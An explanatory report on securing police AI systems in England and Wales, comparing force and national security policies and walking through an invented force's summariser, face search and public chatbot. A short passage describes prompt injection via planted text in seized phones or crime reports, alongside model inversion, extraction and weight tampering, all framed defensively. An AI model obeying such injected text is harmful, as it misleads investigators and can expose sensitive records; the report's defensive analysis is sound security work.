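# Securing AI in policing: network segregation, dedicated models and limits on what a model reveals

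## What are police forces protecting when they deploy AI?

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search and summarise investigation material, to recognise faces and, increasingly, to answer the public. A force here is any police organisation that buys, builds or runs such a system. Most of the data these systems handle is law enforcement data, which a force processes to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime, or to carry out criminal penalties. Forces already had a duty to protect this data, but AI complicates it by giving people a new way to reach the records, and because the model and the traces of its use are also worth stealing. According to the College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning*, guidance from the professional body for policing in England and Wales, AI brings a heightened risk of cyberattack and of unlawful disclosure of sensitive force data.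 The disclosure risk is greatest with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Police security rules, such as a joint Surrey and Sussex policy, have begun to include controls specific to AI, among them network segregation, dedicated models and limits on what a model's answers reveal.

### What forces use AI for

In *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing in England and Wales, lists the uses it considers most promising, including summarising case files, redacting text and video, recognising faces and number plates, sorting calls to the non-emergency number 101, and transcribing or translating statements. Chief officers have so far paid for most police AI out of their core budgets. The government has added over £50 million in grants since the 2024 election and plans another £115 million over three years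 for AI and automation. Some of this money pays for PoliceAI, a new national centre that tests tools on behalf of all forces but will not run them. The Home Office expects individual forces or other national services to host most models, and it leaves assessments of their cyber security to the Police Digital Service, a separate national body. The force that adopts a model will therefore do much of the daily work of keeping it safe.

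A language model comes closest to sensitive records when it summarises case files. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes a November 2025 workshop where police, officials and researchers tried out several systems, including a chatbot that summarises the files in a force's records system for an officer taking over an investigation. In the United States, Mark43 (2026), which supplies police records software, markets AI features built into the data and workflows that agencies already use. PoliceAI plans pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27 to triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence, with every force to follow in 2027, according to Government Technology's *Government launches PoliceAI*. These tools are attractive because they can save time. In one early trial, mentioned in Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*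 (2026), a kidnapping team got through 800 hours of footage in three hours.

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, identify 15 policing tasks that language models could take on within five years, from looking up policy to drafting witness statements. Many are already in trials. They expect most of the tools to use commercial, general-purpose models with little or no further training on police data, so an officer's question may well go to a computer that an outside company owns. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, explains that forces have been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Concerns about accuracy and accountability, rather than hacking, prompted the pause.

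Redaction tools blank out names, faces and other details before a force passes material on, so the tools themselves must receive the unredacted version. The Home Office estimates that audio and video redaction tools would save the equivalent of 550 full-time posts a year if every force adopted them.

Live face recognition compares the faces in front of a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. Forces compile a list before each deployment and typically discard it afterwards, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. The government credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Ben Russell, the national policing lead for the technology, wants a standing national watchlist of serious offenders. This would help officers find suspects who travel, but it would let a thief steal more data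 from a single list.

Members of the public can now talk to police AI directly. In November 2025 Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched Bobbi, a virtual assistant for non-emergency questions. Bobbi answers only from information that the two forces supplied, and people cannot use it to report a crime, as Police Professional reported in *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). Salesforce, its supplier, says Bobbi draws on 91 approved articles and has no access to the open internet. Published figures on Bobbi's performance differ, and neither source explains how they were counted. Salesforce claims about 200 conversations a day, 45% of them resolved without staff. Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) gives a resolution rate of over 75% and a total of more than 10,000 interactions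 since launch, though 200 a day would reach 10,000 in under two months.

Other services take in information as well as giving it out. *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system* (Elworthy, 2026) describes a pilot that lets Cambridgeshire residents report some non-emergency crimes in conversation with an AI system. After pilots in 15 forces, the government is also backing software that works out why someone has rung 101 and redirects calls meant for councils or other bodies, according to the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*.

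### An invented force

Marlshire Police is an invented force with three AI systems, each a simple version of something real forces use or are testing.

The first is a case-file summariser. A detective types a question about an investigation and receives a short answer with references to documents in Marlshire's records system. The second is a face-search service. An officer submits a picture, perhaps a still from a shop camera, and receives a list of possible matches from the force's custody photographs, each with a confidence score that shows how strongly the model supports it. The third is an assistant on the public website, which answers from approved articles on topics such as parking and lost property. Marlshire would like to connect the assistant to its crime records so that victims can ask how their case is going. Real forces have good reason to want this. According to Salesforce,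 people chasing an update made roughly 400,000 calls a year to Bobbi's two forces, nearly half of all their non-emergency calls.

Marlshire rents the language model behind its summariser and its website assistant from a cloud supplier, and runs face search on its own servers.

### One question, from the keyboard to the log

Suppose a Marlshire detective asks the summariser which addresses a burglary suspect has used since March.

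The detective first signs in. The password, or the digital token that keeps the session open, is worth stealing because a thief can use it to see the same records as the detective. The question the detective then asks the AI is also worth stealing, because it includes the name of someone the police are interested in, who may not know that yet.

The detective's question then goes to the application, the ordinary software around the model. The application checks what the detective may see, adds standing instructions and passes everything to the model. It has its own credentials for the records system and the supplier's model. These often give access to more data than any single officer's account does, so an intruder who takes over the application may be able to read records from many cases or change its instructions unnoticed.

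Retrieval comes next. The application fetches documents from a store and gives them to the language model with the user's question. Calder and colleagues explain that this lets a model use new material without retraining. Developers commonly build a separate searchable index of the files for speed, and that index is a second copy to protect. Retrieval also makes existing carelessness more dangerous. If Marlshire has left a sensitive file open to every officer, few would have come across it themselves, but the summariser can find it in seconds. The College of Policing says weak access controls are among the faults that AI can expose.

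An attacker can also use the documents themselves for prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly treats text in a question or document as an instruction. A suspect could put such text in a message on a phone he expects detectives to seize, and a member of the public could put it in a crime report. Most organisations write a good part of the documents they store, but much of a police force's evidence comes from people with an interest in misleading it.

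The model turns the question and the documents into an answer, which depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights of a general commercial model are mainly the supplier's secret. If a force has trained a model further on its own case files, the weights may retain traces of those files, so stealing the weights could also expose police data. Someone who altered the weights could change the answers without changing any records. While the model runs, the machine's memory also holds the question and the retrieved passages. Information may also escape through a side channel, meaning through timing, memory or traffic patterns rather than through the answer itself.

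The answer that goes back to the detective may contain more than the detective should see, or a false address that an attacker arranged. An error can also last beyond the conversation. One participant in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe worried that a wrong summary would persist after a handover. Someone who can ask many questions can also learn things that no single answer contains. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. Model inversion means reconstructing features of the training data or inputs, such as the rough look of a face. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or some of its weights, by querying it.

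Last, the application writes the exchange to a log. Marlshire has to keep one because, as Thorne points out, a defence lawyer may ask what an officer put into the system, what came out and whether a complete record exists. But a log of every detective's questions also shows, in one place, what the force is investigating, so a thief would want to read it and a corrupt officer might want to alter it.

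### Who would attack

Criminals want to know whether the police are watching them and who is informing on them. After American police files were stolen in 2020, Stewart Baker, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that he thought organised crime groups would already have searched the files for their own names. Marlshire's summariser would be more useful to criminals than a set of documents, because they could ask it questions.

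The same article reproduces a warning from the National Fusion Center Association, which represents American intelligence-sharing offices, that foreign states, hacktivists and financially motivated criminals might all use the stolen data to attack police agencies and their staff. A foreign intelligence service is more patient and better equipped than an ordinary criminal. It might copy entire databases to identify officers and informants, or try to gain long-term access through a supplier.

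Insiders can do harm through accounts they already have. In Derbyshire, a detective is suspended and under criminal investigation for allegedly telling a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions. Thorne notes that the investigation continues and that nobody has brought charges. If the allegations are true, the detective altered evidence rather than stealing it, and defences against outsiders would not have prevented this. Staff can also cause harm without meaning to. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, is running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct with AI, and its director general has warned that staff may break rules they don't know about, perhaps only to speed up a task. An officer who pastes a witness statement into an unapproved chatbot sends law enforcement data outside the force, whatever the motive.

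Anyone can probe the website assistant without a stolen password, because it is open to the public. Most people who try to trick it are probably curious or bored, but they can still do damage. When Bobbi launched, the forces using it said that misuse would draw staff away from real incidents. Criminals can also use the same chat window, as often as the force allows.

### BlueLeaks: one host, many police bodies

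In June 2020 a group called Distributed Denial of Secrets published 269 gigabytes of American police data under the name BlueLeaks. The breach showed how much a single supplier's failure could expose, though it did not involve AI.

The data came from 251 websites, according to The Intercept's *Hack of 251 Law Enforcement Websites Exposes Personal Data of 700,000 Cops* (2020). Most of it belonged to fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, but local police departments and training academies also lost data. It included private details for more than 711,000 accounts. At one Californian centre, these details included home addresses, mobile numbers and supervisors' names. Netsential, a Texas web firm, had built every site on the same software and hosted them all in Houston.

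The most likely explanation of the breach comes from the fusion centres' alert, which KrebsOnSecurity obtained. An intruder apparently used one customer's compromised account and the platform's upload feature to introduce malicious content, and could then take other customers' data. The details remain unsettled. In The Intercept's *Law Enforcement Websites Hit by BlueLeaks May Have Been Easy to Hack* (2020), a reporter who also advised the group that published the files found two "web shells" in them, programs that let an outsider control a server through a browser. The reporter's best guess was that the intruder exploited a flaw in how the sites built their database queries, but there was no direct evidence for this. On either account, separate organisations relied on the same software to hold their data, so a way into one site was probably a way into the others.

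Forces still share suppliers, often for sensible reasons such as cost and cooperation. In November 2026 Mark43 (2026) announced contracts with seven English forces for a cloud records system that will serve about 30,600 users. Nothing suggests that the system has Netsential's faults, but the more customers a supplier has, the more it matters how well it keeps their data separate.

### The three controls

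Network segregation means dividing a network into zones and allowing only listed connections between them. It is mainly meant to stop lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised system to others on the same network. Marlshire might put its website assistant in a zone with no route to the face-search servers, so that someone who broke into the assistant could not reach the custody photographs from there. Egress control limits which outside destinations a system may contact. The summariser could then reach the supplier's model but not an unknown server abroad, which makes it harder to send stolen files out. The protection depends on which connections are permitted, and it weakens with each useful link added to the records system.

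A dedicated model is a model instance that serves only one customer. The usual alternative is a multi-tenant service, in which several customers, called tenants, use the same software, model or hardware. Each tenant's share of the service is administered separately, and the supplier relies on logical separation, meaning software rules that keep customers apart on shared equipment. Those rules can fail, and a side channel can sometimes get round them. However, "dedicated" can mean different things in a contract. Marlshire might get its own copy of the weights on hardware that other customers also use, its own hardware running the same weights as everyone else, or both its own copy and its own hardware. A force needs to ask which of these it is buying to know what is separated from other customers.

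Limits on what a model reveals apply even when nobody has broken in. Marlshire could hide or round the confidence scores in face search, cap the number of questions a user may ask, and make sure that the summariser retrieves only files the detective is allowed to open. For the website assistant, the safest limit is to give it no confidential records, but Marlshire's plan for victim updates would give it some. Limits also have drawbacks for honest users. For example, an officer who cannot see that a face match scored poorly may trust it too much.

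## What do police security rules ask for, and what do forces disclose?

The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) of Surrey Police and Sussex Police, two neighbouring forces in south-east England, requires network segregation and control over the model's answers, but not dedicated models. It does not specify whether the forces may share a model with a supplier's other customers. The copy dated 26 February 2026 applies to anyone who uses, designs or builds AI for the forces, and suppliers must also comply. Most of the policy deals with bias, data protection and buying. The main security requirements are in Section 6.1, which lists twelve things that staff must ensure on an AI project. Besides the two controls, they include logging, a tested way to stop the AI immediately, and red team testing, in which friendly specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

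### Two clauses in section 6.1

The first clause requires "an appropriate level of network segregation and access control" to limit access to the AI system through lateral movement and direct access. Lateral movement might begin when a Marlshire sergeant opens an infected attachment. The intruder then moves from the sergeant's computer to others until reaching one that can connect to the summariser. In direct access, the attacker goes straight to the AI system, perhaps through an administration page left open to the internet or by signing in with a stolen password. Segregation can put the administration page out of reach, but it won't stop someone with a stolen password who is using a computer that is allowed to connect. This is presumably why the clause also requires access control.

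The clause gives no measure of "appropriate", and the policy does not define what counts as part of an AI system. Marlshire could put its summariser in a guarded zone, leave the searchable index of case files on an ordinary file server, and still claim to have complied. The clause also covers only movement towards the AI system. An attacker who takes over the summariser can use its credentials to reach other systems, and section 6.1 does not ask for controls on outbound traffic. If the force rents its model, part of the system is on a supplier's network, which the force cannot divide into zones itself.

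Other documents may fill some of these gaps. Surrey and Sussex tell staff to read the policy alongside several internal procedures, including one on boundary protection. In 2024, American and allied security agencies issued joint guidance on deploying AI, which also goes into more detail on network design.

The second clause requires staff to manage the information a model returns, so that attackers find it harder to gather "useful attack data". Read most narrowly, this means technical details that would help someone break in, such as software versions, the names of internal systems or the assistant's standing instructions. A broader reading includes confidence scores, because an attacker can use them for model inversion or model extraction. It is less clear whether the clause covers case records. Marlshire's website assistant could do serious harm by revealing a witness's home address, but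 few people would call the address attack data. If the clause does not cover that disclosure, access controls and data protection law have to.

The clause also doesn't explain how staff should manage the answers. Removing error messages, rounding scores and limiting the number of questions would all qualify. The right choice depends on who is asking. Detectives have a use for match scores that strangers on the website do not, but a corrupt detective could misuse the scores despite being authorised to see them.

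There is a reasonable case for drafting the clauses this way, because one policy has to cover redaction software, face recognition and chatbots. A rule that fixed the number of decimal places in a score would suit only some of them and would soon be out of date. But an auditor would struggle to find anyone in breach of clauses like these. In practice, each project's risk assessment determines what "appropriate" means, so the policy's effect depends heavily on how well a force does that assessment.

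### Copilot is preferred but "not confidential"

Section 11 of the policy covers chatbots built on language models. Surrey and Sussex expect staff to choose the tools in Microsoft's software, such as its assistant Copilot, over any alternative. They also warn that information entered into tools like Copilot "is not confidential" and could accidentally become public. Staff may not enter personal, operational or sensitive police data without first consulting the information management team, completing a data protection impact assessment (a written study of the risks to people's privacy) and getting approval from the person who owns the risk. Anyone who may have entered such data without an assessment must follow the forces' data breach procedure.

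The two instructions can both make sense, since Copilot may be the best chatbot for drafting a training notice and still be the wrong place for a victim's statement. But the policy's explanation of the danger may not fit the product the forces have. It tells users to turn off chat history, where they can, so that their questions do not become training data. British Transport Police's *Freedom of Information request ref 01/FOI/25/3672*, a reply about Copilot, describes a setting called Enterprise Data Protection, under which it does not use the force's data to train the model. If Surrey and Sussex have that setting, their warning overstates the risk from training. Parts of the policy may also be out of date, since its definitions still mention Google Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024.

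Even if a supplier promises not to train on police data, a software fault, a stolen account or a dishonest employee at the supplier could still expose that data. The advice to turn off chat history may conflict with section 6.1, which requires logging for each AI system. The forces could meet both requirements by keeping a central log that doesn't depend on the user's chat history, but the policy does not mention one.

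Sussex Police and Surrey Police's *FOI Super Response* (2026), dated 21 August, is a standing answer to the many freedom of information (FOI) requests the forces receive about AI. According to the document, Copilot is the only language model that either force has approved. The forces have turned off "web grounding" so that Copilot cannot send data to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and they have restricted the personal data and law enforcement data that staff may enter. Staff may not use Copilot for witness statements or any other evidence, a position that the forces say the Crown Prosecution Service has confirmed.

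Turning off web grounding is a sound form of egress control because it works whether or not an officer remembers the rules. The restriction on data relies on officers following guidance even when they are busy. The public can't tell from either restriction whether the forces share Copilot's model or hardware with other Microsoft customers. In the same answer, the forces list an "AI Server Proof of Value" among planned projects. The name suggests they might try running AI on their own machine, which would be directly relevant to the question of dedicated models, but they give no details.

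### The national rules behind a force's policy

Alongside forces' own policies, Police Digital Service's *National Policing Community Security Policy* (2025) applies to the policing bodies in what it calls the "Community of Trust", and to suppliers and partners that hold or can access police information. The Police Information Assurance Board approved the current version, 1.5, in September 2025. Members have a responsibility to adhere to the policy, though a companion document provides a process for exceptions.

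The three-paragraph section on AI requires some measures and only recommends others. AI systems "shall" have appropriate governance and a risk assessment, their developers "shall" follow secure development principles, and members "shall" keep an inventory of all their AI systems. The paragraph on technical protection uses the weaker "should" when it recommends security controls throughout a system's life. These controls are meant to prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful material to the training data, and other manipulation of the model. The AI section does not mention information leaking through a model's answers.

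Two general sections come closer to the controls discussed here. One requires members to configure network equipment to divide networks into domains, and the other requires them to protect the confidentiality of information as an application receives, processes and outputs it. Both apply to an AI system because it runs on a network and is an application. The policy also requires members to put security terms into suppliers' contracts and to set basic controls for cloud services, and a separate police guideline covers the cloud in more detail. A force could use these provisions to argue for a dedicated model, but version 1.5 does not call for one.

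More specific requirements should be in Police Digital Service's *NCSP Artificial Intelligence & LLM (Large Language Models) standard v1.1* (2024). The national catalogue of police standards lists it as live, and Surrey and Sussex tell staff to consider the national AI standard when they buy or develop AI. The standard's public entry is a short abstract that describes a set of control requirements and a more detailed section for developers and data scientists. The entry doesn't include the requirements, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the standard has a clause on dedicated or shared models. On 30 October 2024, the standard replaced Police Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the catalogue. The two abstracts are almost identical, so they don't show what changed apart from the addition of language models to the title.

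The same is true of Police Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment v1.0* (2025). Its abstract describes a structured way to assess the security risks of AI at every stage of a system's life. The catalogue grades it as guidance, although the abstract calls it a standard. The College of Policing treats it as optional, telling forces they can use it as a template for an assessment led by their own information security team. That team should examine how the proposed tool works, how data moves through it and what protection it needs.

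Forces must therefore carry out a risk assessment, but using the national template appears to be optional. Two forces could buy the same summariser, assess it differently and disagree on how much segregation is "appropriate". That might be justified if one force connected it to covert intelligence and the other to its dog-handling manual, but it would be harder to justify if the only difference was how much time each security team had.

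### What to ask a supplier

Surrey and Sussex acknowledge in their policy that most of the AI police forces use comes from outside. They tell staff to work with suppliers to understand the risks, because the forces remain responsible for a system's outputs. Suppliers must meet existing standards on identity, access control and authentication. The policy also raises the question of who owns the training data, but it doesn't list questions about what happens to one force's data on equipment that several customers share.

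The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) provides questions for buyers to ask suppliers, adapted from a questionnaire by the Norfolk and Suffolk forces. If several organisations share a tool, the buyer should ask which controls separate their data. Other questions cover encryption, past security testing, monitoring, and how the supplier keeps police data off the open internet. The buyer should also ask for everything the supplier will use the data for, whether the data will stay in the UK, and whether the supplier will seek the force's consent before moving it abroad.

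The question about shared tools is the nearest thing to a dedicated-model requirement in the published police guidance covered here. It is useful, but a supplier could give a true but incomplete answer. If Marlshire's supplier replied that each customer has a separate, encrypted database, that would be true of stored files. It would leave out whether every customer's questions pass through the same copy of the model, whether they are in the same machine's memory at the same time, and whether the supplier's engineers can read the logs. A supplier could also train a shared model on data from several forces while storing each force's data separately. The question about purposes might reveal this if the buyer insisted on a full answer. Marlshire would do better to ask about each part of the service in turn, starting with the weights and hardware and ending with the logs and backups.

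The College also warns against becoming dependent on one supplier and suggests rolling short-term contracts and open standards. A force that can leave its supplier is in a stronger position to demand separation, though each change of supplier gives another company access to the force's data and creates another copy to delete. All of this is advice, and College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025), the overview to this guidance, makes clear that the guidance adds no new obligations.

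### The FBI, Europe and a benefits ministry

American police work under a much longer document, the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024). It sets minimum requirements for protecting criminal justice information, the American counterpart of the data discussed in this report. The requirements apply to everyone with access to that information, including contractors, and agencies may set stricter rules. A company that runs a system for the police must also maintain a security programme under an annex, the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services Security Addendum* (2024). British forces rely on individual contracts to bind suppliers in this way.

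The 2024 edition, version 6.0, includes controls on the flow of information, on connections inside a system and on "least privilege", the principle that each user and program should have only the access it needs. These controls apply to AI whether or not they mention it, so if an American police department's summariser reads criminal records, it falls under the same rules as any other system that handles them.

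The FBI released the current edition, version 6.1, in June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists the changes, which include amendments on staff training, encryption, the destruction of storage media and checks for software flaws, but no control specific to AI. One small change could still matter for AI. Agencies already had to document where their systems process and store criminal justice information, and now they must also document where those systems transmit it. For a summariser, that would include the connection to the supplier's model whenever a question or a retrieved passage contained such information. A department that documented this properly would have done much of the preparation for segregating its network.

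New editions of the security rules reach police departments at different times. The Texas Department of Public Safety has told agencies to start looking for gaps between their systems and version 6.1, which it says expands the guidance on approved cloud services. But its page of rules and audit forms, *CJIS Policy & Documents* (2024), lists the older version 5.9.5 as the current policy until 31 March 2027. A Texas police department could therefore pass an audit while still having work to do to meet the newest rules.

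The European standards body ETSI has taken the opposite approach and written a standard only for AI. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. They include securing the infrastructure and supply chain, monitoring the system's behaviour, and deleting data and models properly. For each principle, the standard indicates who in the supply chain is mainly responsible. That could help a force like Marlshire, whose summariser depends on both its own staff and a cloud supplier. ETSI also defines model inversion, a danger that the AI section of the British police policy leaves out.

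The standard grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code that ministers intended as the basis for an international standard. ETSI adopted its version on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. European standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a force could write this one into a contract. ETSI has a companion document on how to check whether a system conforms, so the force could also ask for evidence of conformity.

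The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British state benefits and holds sensitive data about millions of people, focuses on how people use AI tools. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated on 9 April 2026, prohibits staff from giving an AI tool personal data, unpublished code or information marked as sensitive unless a governance board has approved it. Suppliers need the department's explicit approval to share the same kinds of data and must declare which AI tools they use. The policy has no clause on network segregation, dedicated models or limits on answers, although other DWP security policies might cover them.

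It is more precise than the police policies in two respects. It defines "must" as a requirement and "should" as a recommendation. It also requires staff to get approval again if they want to use an approved tool in a significantly different way, for example by adding personal data. Marlshire could borrow this rule, because a security review of its present website assistant would be of little use once the assistant could open crime records.

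### Which of these rules bind a force?

"Binding" here means that an organisation has imposed the rule on its members, staff or users, because none of the documents in the table is an Act of Parliament. Forces must also obey data protection law, whatever their policies contain.

| Document | Binding or advisory | Closest match to the three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Police Digital Service: national security policy | Binding on members of the Community of Trust and on suppliers with police data; exceptions possible | Networks divided into domains; protection of what applications output |
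| Police Digital Service: AI and LLM standard | A standard that supports the national policy | Control requirements, which the public abstract does not list |
| Police Digital Service: AI risk assessment | Guidance | A method for deciding which protections a system needs |
| Surrey Police and Sussex Police: AI policy | Binding on the two forces' staff; suppliers must comply in their work for the forces | Network segregation; management of the model's answers |
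| College of Policing: supplier questions | Advice | Separation of customers' data in a shared tool |
| FBI: CJIS policy | Binding minimum for people with access to American criminal justice information | Information flow; internal connections; least privilege |
| ETSI: AI security standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Secure infrastructure and supply chain |
| DWP: AI security policy | Binding on the department's staff and suppliers, but not on police | Approval before sensitive data goes into an AI tool |

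The binding rules for British police forces give some support to segregation and rather less to limits on a model's answers. Separation from a supplier's other customers appears only as a question to ask.

### What forces say when the public asks

Freedom of information (FOI) law lets anyone request information that a public body has recorded, subject to exemptions for matters such as national security and crime prevention. Police replies to FOI requests show that some forces have written down their rules more fully than others. Surrey and Sussex publish their AI policy. British Transport Police's policy requires staff to get approval from the force's Cyber and Information Assurance Board for any novel use of AI.

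Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, has finished only some of its AI policies. The force released an acceptable use policy for Copilot Chat, dated January 2026, in *Policies and training on the use of Generative AI Tools*, its reply to an April 2026 request. Its general AI policy was still a draft. The force had given staff guidance on Copilot Chat through its intranet in August 2025, five months before the date of the Copilot Chat policy.

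Devon & Cornwall Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request ref* (2026) names no AI policy but describes a review procedure. A working group on emerging technology considers each proposal first, and those it supports go to an ethics committee. Staff must complete a data protection impact assessment before any trial. This force has less in writing than Surrey and Sussex, but a working group that questions proposals closely might protect data better than twelve requirements that nobody checks. The replies do not show how well either arrangement works.

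The disclosures show that evaluation is scarce. British Transport Police, Devon and Cornwall, and Avon and Somerset all received the same questions, and none held any evaluations of their AI systems. Devon and Cornwall explained that they were still in the trial phase, although the only tool they named was a redaction product whose trial had already ended. Avon and Somerset Police's *Use of AI Technologies* lists a one-year contract worth £448,500 for Söze, a platform that takes in evidence and searches it for patterns and links. The force had run proof-of-concept and proof-of-value exercises with Söze, yet it held no evaluation, audit or performance review of any AI system. "Not held" means that the force has no such record, though officers may well have discussed what they thought of Söze without leaving a document for others to inspect.

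Avon and Somerset also have no central record of the errors that generative AI tools make. Staff must check what the tools produce, but the training is optional and the force does not record how many people have completed it. These gaps matter for security as well as accuracy. If a prompt injection led a chatbot to give several officers the same false answer, each might correct it without reporting it. A central record could help the security team notice the pattern.

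The same force trains no AI models of its own. A model that was never trained on police files cannot reveal them through membership inference or model inversion. However, not training models does not protect files that a model receives through retrieval, or data that a supplier trains on in breach of its contract.

Forces also withhold a lot, sometimes inconsistently. Avon and Somerset refused one person a complete list of their generative AI tools, arguing that criminals could combine it with other forces' replies to work out what the police can do. Yet they named four AI products in response to another request. The requests differed in scope, and the argument about combining small disclosures is serious, but it only works if a force applies it to every reply. Surrey and Sussex do not normally name suppliers or software, and may withhold configurations. Keeping network plans secret is reasonable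 because they would help an attacker, but it also means the public cannot check that networks are segregated.

The only technical settings in these replies are for Copilot, specifically web grounding at Surrey and Sussex and Enterprise Data Protection at British Transport Police. No force says how it segregates an AI system, whether it has a dedicated model or how it limits answers. The requesters did not ask about these things directly, so their absence from the replies is weak evidence of whether forces have such controls.

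Surrey and Sussex, however, contradict one of their own rules. Their policy makes a governance board responsible for ensuring that the forces keep a register of the AI systems they use, partly to help answer FOI requests. Section 6.1 separately requires an asset inventory entry for each system. But when people asked for such a list, the forces replied that compiling a system-by-system inventory was impractical because suppliers build AI into so much ordinary software and update it so often. The forces may have a register of their main AI projects and mean only that it leaves out these built-in features. But the national policy requires an inventory of all AI systems and recommends assessing AI features inside other software too. If a routine update adds an AI feature and nobody lists it, the feature will run in the same part of the network as its host software, with the same access to police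 records.

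## How does network segregation contain an attack on an AI system?

Segregation should keep an intruder who is already on the force's network from reaching the AI system, and keep an intruder who has taken over the AI system from reaching police records. The Surrey and Sussex clause addresses only the first risk. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and allied agencies, advises organisations to manage risks both to and from an AI system. The second risk may matter more for Marlshire's summariser, because it can read so many case files.

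### Building the zones

On a flat network, any computer can try to connect to any other. Marlshire would first sort the parts of its summariser into zones: officers' computers, the application, the model, the document store with its searchable index, and the logs. The records system serves the whole force, so it needs a zone of its own. Firewalls between the zones check each attempted connection.

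The firewalls should block every connection that isn't on an allow list, a policy known as default denial. Each entry names the machine that may start a connection, the machine it may reach and the service it may use there. Blocking only known dangers is easier to set up, but it fails if an attacker finds a route that nobody thought of. The NSA recommends using allow lists and running the model in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can access.

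To write the list, Marlshire must know which connections its systems need. Police Digital Service's *Technical Security Management* (2025), a national standard, requires forces to document the data flows they expect for systems and users. A complete record is hard to produce. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, says more research is needed on whether AI can prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use, or find every network call a program could make. In practice, a force is likely to watch its traffic for a few weeks and list what it sees. It could then miss a connection used only for a quarterly backup, and learn of the omission when the backup fails.

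Officers' computers should connect only to a gateway, a server that receives requests on the application's behalf. The gateway checks that the officer has signed in, limits how many questions it accepts per minute and rejects badly formed requests. Microsoft recommends such rate limits and format checks for AI services.

Behind the gateway, each program needs its own service identity, an account for a program rather than a person. If the application and the indexing program shared one account, an attacker who stole it would get the powers of both, and investigators could not tell from the logs which program had done what. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the American research organisation RAND, recommends giving each application its own access token with the fewest privileges it needs. It also advises restricting the internal services that a language model can reach.

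The application should not have a general login to the records database. Marlshire could instead put a read-only interface in front of the database, a small service that can fetch a document for a particular officer but has no command for changing, deleting or bulk copying. Both the interface and the index should check proof of the detective's own sign-in, not just a name that the application supplies. Otherwise an intruder who controlled the application could request files in the chief constable's name.

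With egress control, the firewall can block traffic to every outside destination except the supplier's model. The rule has to cover all outgoing traffic, including the look-ups that turn website names into addresses.

Administrators can change the firewalls, so they need a separate, more closely guarded route. NSA advises extra sign-in checks and privileged access workstations (computers reserved for administration). Developers also need their own environment. A downloaded model can contain malicious code, so NSA recommends inspecting it in a secure development zone before it enters the main network. The police standard applies to both test and live environments, although test environments tend to get less protection, even when they contain copies of real case files.

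Marlshire's face-search service needs one more zone for its model's weights, because the force stores them on its own servers. NSA suggests isolating weights in a highly restricted zone and requiring two people to approve access. Marlshire can't do this for the summariser, because the supplier holds its weights.

Much of this is ordinary network security, and British police already have a standard for it. Police Digital Service's *NCSP Network Security v1.2* (2025) sets minimum controls for the "security and segregation" of network services, though its abstract does not mention AI. This standard replaced the service's *Cyber Network Security Standard v1.0* (2023), whose abstract lists external connections, firewalls and remote maintenance among the areas covered. All three matter for the summariser. DWP's *Security Standard Network Security Design* sets minimum technical measures for the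 benefits department's networks, separately from its AI policy.

### The summariser's permitted connections

Marlshire's allow list might look like this. The firewalls would block anything not listed in the first two columns, and the gateway, the interface and the programs' own permissions would enforce the rest.

| From | To | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' computers | Gateway | Questions and answers, after sign-in | Direct contact with the application, index or logs |
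| Gateway | Application | Well-formed requests, up to a set rate | Administration commands |
| Application | Records interface | Reading a file that the detective may open | Changes, deletions, bulk copying |
| Application | Document index | Searches limited to the detective's permissions | Copying the whole index |
| Application | Supplier's model | The question and the retrieved passages | Every other outside address |
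| Application | Log store | Adding entries | Reading, changing or deleting entries |
| Indexing program | Records interface and index | Reading new files and adding them to the index | Any outside connection |
| Administration workstations | Each zone's control page | Changes by named staff, with an extra sign-in check | Email and web browsing |
| Security team | Log store | Reading entries | Changing entries |

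The table has no row for the development environment because that environment has no connection to the live system. Staff would move approved software to the live system through a separate release process. The indexing program carries the most risk because it has to read every file the summariser might need. Marlshire could reduce that risk by leaving its most sensitive cases out of the index, though detectives would then have to read those files themselves.

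### The same break-in on two networks

Suppose a Marlshire sergeant opens an infected attachment on a Friday evening, and an intruder gains control of the sergeant's computer.

If the network is flat, the intruder scans it and finds the application's administration page. The intruder then finds the password in a shared folder, where an engineer left it, and signs in. The application's settings include a login for the records database, which works from any machine and gives access to every case. By Monday the intruder has copied the database to a server abroad and deleted the log.

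On the segregated network, the intruder can reach the gateway and the usual office systems from the sergeant's computer, but not the administration page. The firewall records the failed attempts, which may alert the security team. The intruder can still wait for the sergeant to sign in and then ask the summariser questions in the sergeant's name.

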